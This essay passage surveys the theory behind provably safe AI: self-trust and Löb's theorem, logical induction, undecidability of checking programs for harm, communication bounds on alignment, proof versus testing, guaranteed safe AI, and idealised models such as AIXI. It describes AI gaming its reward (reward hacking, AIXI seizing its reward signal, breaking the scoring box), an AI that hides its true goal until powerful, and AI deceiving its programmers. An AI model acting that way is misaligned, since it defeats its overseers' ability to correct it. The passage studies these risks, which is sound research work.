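An agent can, however, use a stronger system than its successor's. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that reasons in T₀, but not for one that also reasons in T₁. Each successor therefore has to use a weaker system than the one before it. An AI that starts with a series of a million such systems will run out after a million rewrites. Strong Friendliness has to survive any number of rewrites, so no finite number of systems is enough. The AI's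 mathematics would also get weaker with each rewrite, even though the rewrites were meant to make it smarter.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. A cruder solution is for A₁ to check only that A₀ follows the same rule, not whether the rule is sound. If T is sound, every generation will then be safe. But no generation could replace T with a better system, because none of them can justify the rule that keeps them safe.

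Yudkowsky did not think the whole project depended on this problem. In a 2013 discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said that Löb's theorem was "not a big obstacle to AI" and that a real design might never run into it. He valued the problem because, unlike most problems in Friendly AI, it was precise enough for other people to work on.

### Trust without certainty

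The problem is easier for agents that settle for less than certainty. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* describe an agent that proves only that an action is safe up to some fixed depth of reasoning. This avoids the self-reference but fails when the successor needs to reason more deeply. An agent could also use probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Yudkowsky was intrigued by Paul Christiano's suggestion that some of the paradoxes come from demanding infinite precision.

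The main advance came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved, and revises them as it computes. They treated these probabilities as prices in a betting market and required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. As a result, the algorithm's current probabilities eventually take account of the ones it will assign later. Given the information that it will later assign a statement a probability of at least 90%, it assigns that statement a probability of at least about 90% now.

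This largely removes the obstacle for beliefs, but logical induction doesn't cover how an AI should decide what to do. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every possible observation. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If the agent's reward depends only on its outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

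The proof is short because its agent decides everything at the start and so avoids the hard part, which is trusting a later self. No realistic agent could plan for every observation in advance, so Demski and colleagues also considered a version that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can end up with a worse result than it could have achieved. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between, and it gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red and get only $5. It would then have a good reason to rewrite itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

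To prove that this second agent tiles, Demski and colleagues had to assume that it never faces such traps, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They present their results as sketches and say that tiling theorems are still a long way from yielding much practical advice. Their theorems also show only that an agent has no positive reason to change itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so.

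Even a perfect tiling theorem would solve only part of the problem. An AI whose goal was to fill the universe with paperclips could tile just as well as a Friendly one, so someone would still have to prove that the original goal was good.

### No program can check every program

No program that checks AIs from the outside, by reading their code, can correctly report for every AI whether it will ever cause harm.

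Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads the code of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, D stops if H predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, so H is wrong either way.

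No program can perfectly check whether other programs are harmful, because it could then solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. For any program Q and input x, we can write a program P that runs Q on x in a sealed simulation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if Q stops. P causes harm if and only if Q stops, so a checker that could always determine whether P is harmful could also always determine whether Q stops.

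This is a special case of Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties that depend on what a program does rather than on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. "Never harms anyone" and "produces the best feasible outcome" are both properties of this kind.

Alfonseca, Cebrian, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2021) applied this argument to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argued that a superintelligence could run any program, so a containment system that reliably predicted whether it would do harm would need to solve the halting problem. The mathematics is right, but the title overstates the result, because an operator can contain a program without predicting its behavior, for example by cutting its power after an hour. The proof also assumes unlimited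 memory. A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and someone could in principle find out which by watching it for long enough. This is impractical, since even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states.

The better reply is that designers only need to build one program and prove it safe, not check every program. It is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never do anything else, and Rice's theorem does not rule out proving much more interesting things about programs written with a proof in mind. A checker can also be designed to approve only programs that come with a valid proof. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve one that violated the property it was checking.

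Melo, Máximo, Soma and Castro (2025) make a proposal of this kind in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and conclude that alignment should come from an AI's architecture rather than from checks on a finished model. Designers would build AIs only from a finite set of operations that they had proved to be aligned, which would still allow infinitely many different AIs. Every AI would also have to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

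A guarantee that a program will halt is useful because it rules out the endless computations that make Turing's problem unsolvable. But a program can do great harm before it stops. It could also start another program that doesn't stop, so the guarantee has to cover everything the AI builds, which brings back the problem of successors. Combinations of safe operations are also not always safe. Reading a password file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other may not be. The proposal therefore works only for properties that still hold when operations are combined, and the designers would have to find a definition of alignment that meets this condition.

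### How much communication agreement takes

Even if a proof is possible, getting human values into the AI may take too long. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this problem in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and published the final version as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

Nayebi models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, exchange messages, and update their beliefs perfectly. They have agreed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

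In the worst case, no method of communication can achieve this with fewer than about

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, give or take a constant factor. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, but greater precision is cheap. Unlimited computing power does not help, because the limit is on how much the agents have to tell each other.

Whether encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, as Nayebi concludes, depends on M, the number of objectives. Yudkowsky's illustration of human values had 245 parts. With one person, one AI and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 245 × 4 × 6.6, or about 6,500 bits, which is less than a page of text. The number of bits becomes unmanageable only if M grows as fast as the number of states. A world described by 300 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe,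 and nobody could discuss a separate objective for each. But human values may well have too much structure to require that, since people judge new situations by principles they already hold.

The number of states is the more serious problem. For a class of methods in which each bit of a message shifts the agents' beliefs only moderately, and in which they first reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way, Nayebi proves a higher minimum of about

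M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart those starting beliefs are. D can be astronomically large even when there is only one objective.

Agents with limited computing power do worse still if they learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If one agent gives a disaster a probability of one in a billion, another gives it zero, and they agree on everything else, they may need around a billion samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi infers that training will miss some rare and dangerous states in a large enough space of states, so reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in that space. Reward hacking is when an AI scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. Nayebi's argument is strong against relying on random sampling, but weaker against an AI that can work out from general principles that a state it has never seen would be a disaster.

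Nayebi calculates an upper bound on the computation one method needs for two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very lax standards of agreement. The bound is roughly 10 to the power of 10¹³, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The method would be hopeless if it really needed that much computation, but it may need less, and the bound doesn't rule out other methods.

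Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible. Agents with unlimited computing power can always reach it after a number of messages that grows in proportion to

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

Alignment therefore stays feasible when there are few objectives, few agents and a manageable set of states. Any noise in the messages must also be fairly well behaved. Nayebi recommends seeking a small set of values that nearly everyone accepts, concentrating tests on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous, and designing conversations that exploit the structure of a task. Strong Friendliness requires agreement about everything people value in every environment, so these conditions favour weak Friendliness, which requires agreement only about catastrophes in a limited set of environments.

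The model leaves out two things that strong Friendliness also requires. Even if people and an AI agree about what is good, both could be wrong, or the AI could do something else.

### Proof against testing

Most engineers establish that something is safe by testing it as well as by reasoning about it. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, debated three critics about how far testing could go. The critics were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Stanford computer science graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements that all five had approved.

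Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a statistical guarantee only for exactly what it covered. If you draw 1,000 items from a well-mixed barrel and none is faulty, the next one probably won't be either. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that has become superintelligent, because it has options that it never had during the tests and may have rewritten the code that the engineers tested.

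He again used the example of an AI that aims to make people smile. While it is weak, it can do this only by making them happy, and it passes 10,000 tests in a row. Once it is powerful enough, it makes smiley faces instead. Its goal never changed, and it could always distinguish smiles from happiness. The programmers misunderstood its goal because they had looked only at its behaviour.

This is why Yudkowsky doubted that testing could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligence. He thought that anyone who could justify 90% for such a complex system could probably add more nines with a little extra effort. If they couldn't, he suspected that the 90% did not come from a valid calculation. He was not rejecting 90% as too low because he wanted 99.99999%.

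Steinhardt answered that an AI as fragile as the one in the example would never become powerful. The world changes constantly, even for a system that is not superintelligent, so an AI that simply repeated what had worked before would fail long before it could threaten anyone. Amodei agreed that safety and competence might go together, since many potentially dangerous AIs would have crippling misconceptions about the world. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI must work to be safe, but held that an unsafe AI could work too.

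Yudkowsky's position in this exchange is stronger because of a difference between beliefs and values that he pointed out later in the conversation. An AI that believes objects fall upwards has a chance to notice the mistake when its plans fail, but if a tenth of its values are wrong, its plans still succeed and nothing in the world corrects them. Steinhardt's argument gives good reason to expect that a powerful AI will understand the world, and probably people too, but it doesn't show that the AI will share people's values. Steinhardt came close to granting this when he said that an AI can't work out which values to have from information about the world alone.

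Steinhardt had a stronger argument about proofs. Muehlhauser had compared Friendly AI to a Mars mission, in which engineers prove some properties of the software, test some parts statistically and build in backups. Steinhardt pointed out that a Mars rover is easier to reason about because space has "not that much stuff" in it. Yudkowsky agreed that logic describes the outside world badly, and wanted theorems about how the AI reasons instead. Ideally, the AI would reason about the world with probabilities, but the part that approved changes to its own code would work like a theorem prover, so that each rewrite did not add another chance of failure.

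The two sides were therefore closer than a contrast between proof and testing suggests. They agreed that much would depend on how easily people could see what an AI was thinking. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate, and Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. Karnofsky thought people should wait for better AI tools before working on the hardest problems, while Yudkowsky feared that by then it would be too late.

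Testing has another limit, even when nothing changes between the test and real use. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below one in a million, engineers need about three million independent trials without a failure. They can run that many trials of a spam filter, but with an AI that might cause a catastrophe they would have to use simulations, and the result would then depend on how closely the simulation resembles the world.

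### What a proof covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general three-part plan for proving that AI systems are safe. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof can show that the probability of harm is below some limit, and need not show that harm is impossible.

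Suppose the engineers of the malaria AI want to release genetically modified mosquitoes and keep them inside ten countries. Their specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that any modified mosquito crosses the outer border. Their world model describes how mosquitoes breed and how far they fly, and the verifier proves that the release plan meets the specification. If the model leaves out the wind, which can carry mosquitoes hundreds of kilometres, the proof is still valid but the mosquitoes may get out. If the specification covers only mosquitoes, the plan could meet it while wiping out a fish that eats their larvae.

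A simple inequality shows how these risks combine:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe, if the model and specification are right) + P(the model is wrong) + P(the specification is wrong).

A proof can reduce the first term to one in a million, but if there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the engineers still can't promise a total risk below 1%.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the best people can expect is guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Nobody has a model of human biology detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can be cautious, for instance by assuming that mosquitoes can fly twice as far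 as anyone has observed, and it can include uncertainty about its parameters. This works well when engineers know roughly what they are uncertain about, but it doesn't help with mechanisms nobody has thought of, which a superintelligence would be unusually good at finding.

The approach also doesn't require people to trust the AI that does the work. In the British government's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple helped to set up, a powerful AI would help build a "gatekeeper" to check what other AI systems proposed to do. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2013, saying he didn't care where a proof came from as long as its source wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could break out and destroy the rest of the system.

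### When proofs become cheap

For decades, proofs took so much work to write that there was good reason to doubt anyone could verify a large AI system. That reason is now much weaker, because AI can write enormous computer-checked proofs. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines, which the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified as correct. People can rely on such a proof without reading it or trusting the AI that wrote it, as long as they trust the much smaller program that checks each step and make sure that the theorem it checked is the one they wanted.

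Mathematics and Friendliness differ most in whether there is a precise statement to prove. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, though nobody has proved it. Nobody has a precise statement of "this AI will not cause a catastrophe", let alone of "this AI will come close to the best feasible outcome". A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the specification is wrong.

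Proofs that are easy to produce can still help people write better specifications. Engineers could ask an AI to search for a plan that everyone would hate and to prove that the plan meets the specification. If the AI found the plan that kills the fish, they could correct the specification and ask again. Each round would remove a mistake but would not show that none were left. People would also still have to recognise bad plans, which they would probably do more reliably for catastrophes than for small departures from the best feasible outcome.

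An AI that proves theorems easily would also let engineers use more detailed world models. They used to simplify their models partly because they couldn't prove anything about complicated ones, and with such an AI they could include details such as wind. But no proof can show that the wind blows as the model describes. Someone has to measure it, and better theorem proving doesn't make that easier. For the malaria AI, the engineers would need measurements from ten countries. For a strongly Friendly AI, which must work in any environment and at any level of power, they would need a model that stayed accurate even after the AI had discovered physics they didn't know.

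## How models that cannot be built guide real engineering

A model can be wrong about the world and still be useful, as long as its users know where it is wrong. Some of the most useful models in computing describe machines with unlimited memory or time, which nobody could build. Yudkowsky and MIRI hoped that similar models would help with Friendly AI.

### The Turing machine

Until the 1930s, mathematicians had no exact definition of a mechanical procedure. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied one by comparing a person who calculates on paper with a very simple machine. The machine has four parts:

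- a tape, which is an endless row of cells, each holding one symbol or a blank;
- a head, which reads and writes one cell at a time and can move one cell to the left or right;
- a state, which is one of a finite number of conditions the machine can be in, and corresponds to the person's state of mind;
- a finite table of rules, which specifies what to write, where to move and which state to enter next for each combination of state and symbol.

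A machine with only one working state can add 1 to any binary number. The head starts on the last digit and follows three rules:

| Symbol under the head | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move left and continue |
| 0 | 1 | Halt |
| Blank | 1 | Halt |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is 11 in binary. The machine changes the last 1 to 0 and moves left, which leaves 1010. It does the same to the next 1, which leaves 1000. It then reads a 0, changes it to 1 and halts. The tape now holds 1100, which is 12. If the machine starts with 111, it changes all three digits to 0 and writes a 1 in a new cell to the left.

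Nobody can build this machine exactly, because it must never run out of new cells. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of possible states and a rule for getting from each one to the next. The number of states is about 2 to the power of the number of bits of memory (Har-Peled, 2020). A computer with one gigabyte of memory has 8 billion bits and therefore about 2^8,000,000,000 states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits.

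For most purposes the Turing machine is still the better description. A full finite-state description of the computer would need an entry for each of those states, while the adding machine needs three rules. The rules also keep working if the computer gets more memory, but the finite-state description would have to be rewritten. In the forum debate *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent*, one side argued on these grounds that ordinary computers count as Turing machines. An opponent replied that every real computer has a limit. A program for the 6502, a chip from the 1970s, can't directly address more than 64 kilobytes, however much memory is installed.

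The opponent was right about the hardware, but programmers can usually ignore the limit because they can predict when a program will reach it. Cryptography is an exception. Anyone with unlimited time could break most codes by trying every key, so the designer of a code has to work out how many steps an attacker could take. The Turing machine is also a poor guide to speed. A real computer can find a name in a sorted list of a million in about 20 steps by jumping to the middle, discarding half the list and repeating. A Turing machine's head moves one cell at a time, so it would pass half a million names before making the first comparison.

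### Four services of an idealised model

An idealised model can show that a task is possible in principle. Turing described a universal machine that reads the rules of any other machine from its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute. Engineers can therefore use the same machine for every kind of calculation, if it has the right program and enough memory.

A model that cannot be built can also supply concepts. To make the universal machine work, Turing had to write a machine's rules as a string of symbols, which meant that one program could treat another as data. Programmers use this idea whenever they compile or download a program, without building anything that resembles his tape. MIRI gives probability theory as another example. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but engineers can learn from the theory that a system that initially assigns a possibility zero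 probability can never learn that it is true.

Models that cannot be built can also show engineers what is impossible, and it helps that a Turing machine has unlimited memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, if no Turing machine can compute something, no computer anyone could build can compute it either. Turing used this principle to show that no general method can decide whether a given logical formula is provable. Because no program can solve the halting problem, programmers write tools that find many endless loops rather than all of them, or they stop a program after a fixed time.

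Finally, an idealised model can be a standard for measuring approximations. A cache is a small, fast memory for data that a computer may soon need again. When it is full, the computer has to discard something. In 1966 the IBM researcher László Bélády described the best rule, which is to discard the item the computer won't need for the longest time. No computer can follow this rule in general, because it would have to know the future. But engineers can record what a program asked for and work out afterwards how well the rule would have done.

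Suppose a cache holds two items and a program asks for A, B, C, A, B, C. A common rule is to throw out the item the program used least recently. With this rule the computer must go to slow memory all six times, compared with four times under Bélády's rule. The engineer therefore knows that a better rule could save at most two trips.

A limit proved for an unlimited machine also applies to every real one, but a proof that something is possible in principle may be of little practical use. The history of computer chess shows how large the gap between principle and practice can be.

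### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

The Mechanical Turk was a figure at a cabinet that seemed to play chess by clockwork. In 1836 the American writer Edgar Allan Poe concluded in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* that a person was hiding inside. He was right, but he thought he could prove it without examining the cabinet. He argued that each step in a calculating machine such as Charles Babbage's follows inevitably from the one before, while no move in chess does. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, he argued, the opponent's free choices would upset the machinery.

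Poe noticed that chess is hard because the possibilities multiply with every move. He didn't see that a fixed procedure can handle free choices by preparing an answer to each one.

Poe's essay in the *Southern Literary Messenger* also argued that a real chess machine would always win. He thought that once an inventor had found the principle for winning one game, winning all of them would be no harder. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, called this a non sequitur. Poe was wrong to think that only the principle mattered, but his claim was nearly right for a computer with unlimited power, since the same method can play every game perfectly (even if perfect play only leads to a draw).

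Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained how a machine could find the best first move in chess. The game has no dice or hidden cards, and every game must end because a rule allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The machine could therefore list every possible continuation, mark each final position as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards to the start.

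A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120. A machine that checked a million of these games a second would take about 10^106 years to choose its first move (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", an understatement). Shannon also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but it would need about 10^43 entries.

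The working-backwards procedure is called minimax because one player tries to maximise the score and the other tries to minimise it. In a toy chess game that ends after White's second move, the score is the value of White's captures minus the value of Black's, with a queen worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1.

| White's first move | Score so far | Black's reply | Score so far | Possible final scores |
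|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook | +5 | Pawn takes queen | −4 | −4 or −3 |
| Queen takes rook | +5 | King moves | +5 | +5 or +8 |
| Bishop takes pawn | +1 | King moves | +1 | +1 or +2 |
| Bishop takes pawn | +1 | Rook takes pawn | 0 | 0 or +1 |

White picks the higher final score on its last move, so the four rows are worth −3, +8, +2 and +1. Black picks the lower value, which is −3 if White took the rook and +1 if White took the pawn. White should take the pawn and finish one point ahead.

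Suppose the computer has no time to look beyond White's first move and just counts pieces. It chooses +5 over +1, takes the rook, loses its queen and finishes three points behind. Stopping early leaves it four points worse off. If it looked one move further, it would compare −4 with 0 and choose correctly, although both numbers would still be wrong. In a longer game, another capture might come just after that point.

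Shannon's practical programs had this weakness because they also stopped early and estimated the score. He proposed estimating it by adding up the values of the pieces, with small corrections for things like weak pawns and freedom of movement. Looking just three moves ahead for each side would produce about a billion positions, and a machine checking a million a second would take more than 16 minutes per move. He therefore suggested that a program follow checks and captures until the position was quiet, and ignore moves that looked pointless.

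Later programmers found a way to skip much of the tree without changing the answer, called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the computer in the toy game has already calculated that taking the pawn is worth +1. Once it finds that if White takes the rook, Black can take the queen and leave White with −3 at best, it doesn't need to examine Black's other reply. With 30 moves available at every turn and the best possible search order, pruning reduces the number of final positions examined in a three-move search from 729 million to about 54,000.

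According to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*, Shannon's paper was the basis for most early chess programs. The first complete working program appeared in 1958. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's designers, credits its special-purpose chips, many processors working in parallel, deeper search of selected lines and complex scoring of positions. Course slides about the paper, also called *Deep Blue*, give the number of chess chips as 480, each able to search at least 2 million positions a second, or about a billion together. At that speed, going through Shannon's 10^43 positions once would still take about 3 × 10^26 years.

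Deep Blue never came close to running the ideal program, but it used that program's main ideas, the tree of moves and the backward calculation. Researchers spent the 47 years between Shannon's paper and the match making the calculation fast enough and finding better estimates of positions.

Shannon's ideal also provides a standard. Programmers have since built his dictionary for endings with up to seven pieces, so they can check an estimated score for one of these endings against the true result. But Shannon noticed that perfect play is an odd standard for players who make mistakes. Two perfect players would agree on the result as soon as they saw the starting position, and to them any winning position would be as good as checkmate next move. A human, or a program with limited time, has to distinguish easy wins from hard ones, which the ideal evaluation does not do.

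### AIXI, an ideal learner

Unlike Shannon's program, which is given the rules of its game, AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment and has to learn its rules. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible.

AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. The weight of a whole sequence of observations and rewards is

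w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

At step k, AIXI then chooses

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of [Σ over oₖ, rₖ of … max over aₘ of [Σ over oₘ, rₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w]].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- k is the current step, and m is the last step for which AIXI plans.
- aᵢ, oᵢ and rᵢ are the action, observation and reward at step i.
- U is a universal Turing machine, and q is a program for it.
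- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight.
- The condition on q means that the program, if it receives those actions, produces exactly those observations and rewards. Programs that contradict what has already happened therefore drop out.
- Σ means "add up", max means "take the largest value", and arg max means "take the action that gives the largest value".

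The long chain of max and Σ in AIXI's equation resembles minimax. AIXI picks the best action at each of its own turns, as White does. At the environment's turns, it takes a weighted sum over everything that might happen instead of assuming the worst.

Suppose only two programs fit all of AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program gets 2³ = 8 times the weight, which in effect gives it a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. AIXI has one step left and must press one of two buttons. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Under the longer program, the left gives 0 and the right gives 10. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1, or about 0.89, for the left button and 1/9 × 10, or about 1.11, for the right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though the program that predicts a reward for it is much less likely.

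A computer could in principle finish the full search that Shannon's perfect chess player requires, but no computer can run AIXI exactly. AIXI considers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing an answer, and because of the halting problem no general method can identify all of those. Hutter also described a version that a computer could run, which considers only programs up to a certain length and gives each a limited time. With a limit of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, there would still be more than 10^90 programs to try.

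Even so, AIXI has shaped how people think about AI. MIRI takes it as evidence that people know how to use brute force to solve problems that have a clear score, including answering questions about pictures. MIRI also reports that the founders of the AI company DeepMind took a related theory, from Shane Legg's thesis, as one of four signs that the time had come to work on general AI. They thought the theory had become clear enough for practical work to begin, though they weren't planning to run AIXI itself.

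The formula doesn't account for a real AI being part of the world. Each program q receives AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards, while AIXI's own calculation happens outside q. So no program in the sum represents an anvil landing on AIXI's computer and ending that calculation. AIXI's hypotheses also can't include an exact copy of AIXI, since every hypothesis is a program and no program can do what AIXI does. AIXI never considers rewriting its own code, and the formula assumes that the world doesn't change while AIXI calculates.

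Another problem is that MIRI's picture-answering program works safely only if the box that scores its answers is indestructible. Otherwise, the plan with the highest score may well be to break open the box and make it always give full marks. AIXI would have the same reason to take control of its reward signal. AIXI is also unsuited to goals about the world itself, such as making diamonds, because it uses its hypotheses only to predict observations and rewards.

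Yudkowsky thought AIXI had advanced the subject partly because it was precise enough to criticise. When someone points out that an AI would seize its own reward signal, its inventor can reply that they meant something else if the description was vague, but not if it was a formula.

### Unbounded analysis and its pitfalls

Yudkowsky uses "unbounded analysis" to mean the study of programs that would need impossibly large computers. An unbounded solution is a program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. His central claim is that if you can't describe such a program, you are confused about the problem itself, and more computing power wouldn't help because you wouldn't know what to do with it.

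Any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one, so if no program could solve a problem with unlimited power, none can solve it with less. But people don't necessarily have to understand a general solution before they can build something useful. Shannon mentions a machine that the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, 22 years before Turing's paper and 36 before Shannon's own, which could checkmate a lone king with a king and rook. Torres y Quevedo did, however, have explicit rules for this small part of chess.

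People can get a working solution without knowing how it works. MIRI describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It oscillated, but it would have failed in a room without the computer. The experiment suggests that people who don't understand a solution will struggle to tell when it will stop working, which is a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim.

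Yudkowsky's practical test is whether you could write the code yet. A philosopher might say that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and represent this quantity with a Greek letter. The theory gives no way to calculate the quantity, though the notation makes it look precise. Someone could discover this problem at a whiteboard, without first programming a chessboard and a way to enter moves.

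He gives several reasons for working with impossible computers. Practical details can hide the main idea, and Poe would have learned more from Shannon's outline than from Deep Blue's code. More capable systems may also be closer to the ideal. Early chess programs had quirks that came from their particular algorithms, while modern ones mostly seem to play good moves. He also thought that existing AI was too limited for useful experiments on questions such as how an AI would reason about changing its own code. That reason is weaker now because AI systems write and revise large programs, so researchers can run at least some of these experiments.

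"Unbounded" can also cover assumptions that have little to do with computing power. A researcher may assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly, is larger than that environment, or can think indefinitely while nothing else happens. Each assumption can make a result useless in practice, however fast the computer is.

Yudkowsky warns that because nobody can run an unbounded program, some mistakes that would show up at once in working code can go unnoticed for years. He also warns that it is easy to simplify away the thing that needed explaining. For example, an AI with unlimited computing power could decide whether to build a successor by simulating it exactly and checking everything it would do. But the AI would then have to be larger than its successor, so this approach can't explain how an AI could safely build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was too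 easy to write as a warning sign. His remedy is to add the missing feature as an explicit requirement, which in this case is the Vingean principle.

Confusion can also hide in a symbol. Suppose a researcher wants to repair AIXI so that it avoids dropping anvils on its own computer, and writes

value of an action = value of its effects on the outside world + R,

where R is the value of its effects on the agent's own hardware. The equation is true, but it doesn't help anyone write the program unless the researcher can explain how to calculate R.

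A model can also create difficulties of its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents may have had trouble with Löb's theorem because they acted only on proofs. Yudkowsky accepted this possibility but thought the model still gave critics a definite challenge, to show how probabilities solve the problem.

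## Whether the method works for Friendliness

MIRI hoped that an idealised Friendly AI could guide engineers as Turing's machine and Shannon's chess player had. It can do so only if someone can describe the ideal, and if a real AI that came close to it would be nearly as good.

### Problems that a faster computer would not solve

In 2015 Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, explained how MIRI chose what to work on. Its researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if the AI had a vast computer and a goal much easier to state than human welfare. If a problem remains under those conditions, slow hardware and the complexity of human values can't be the cause, so some theory must be missing.

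They then kept a problem only if they could do mathematics on it right away, other AI researchers were unlikely to solve it in their normal work, and people couldn't safely leave it to a machine. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example of the last condition. Almost any AI would benefit from better computer vision, so people could let a capable AI work on that problem, but not on how to stop AI systems from deceiving their programmers if it already had a reason to deceive them.

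### A Jupiter-sized computer told to make diamond

Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter with internet access and some robotic factories and laboratories. Its only goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example assumes that it doesn't matter what the computer takes apart to get the carbon. The goal is precise and involves no ethics, yet Soares argued that people didn't know how to write a program that would pursue it.

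The program would have to model the world, predict the outcome of each plan, and rank the outcomes by how much diamond they contained. All three steps have problems.

With unlimited computing power, the diamond computer could look for a model as AIXI does, by trying every program that fits its observations. But AIXI treats its own calculation as separate from the world, while the diamond computer is made of atoms in the world it is modelling. The computer should consider only worlds that contain it, and nobody had worked out which worlds those are or how to compare their simplicity. The computer also has to find the diamond in its model, which is difficult because a program that correctly predicts what its cameras will record need not have any part labelled "carbon".

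Prediction seems to require working out what would follow from each possible action. But the computer runs a fixed program, so it will take only one of them. To evaluate any other, it has to assume that its code produces an output that the code doesn't produce. This assumption leads to a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows.

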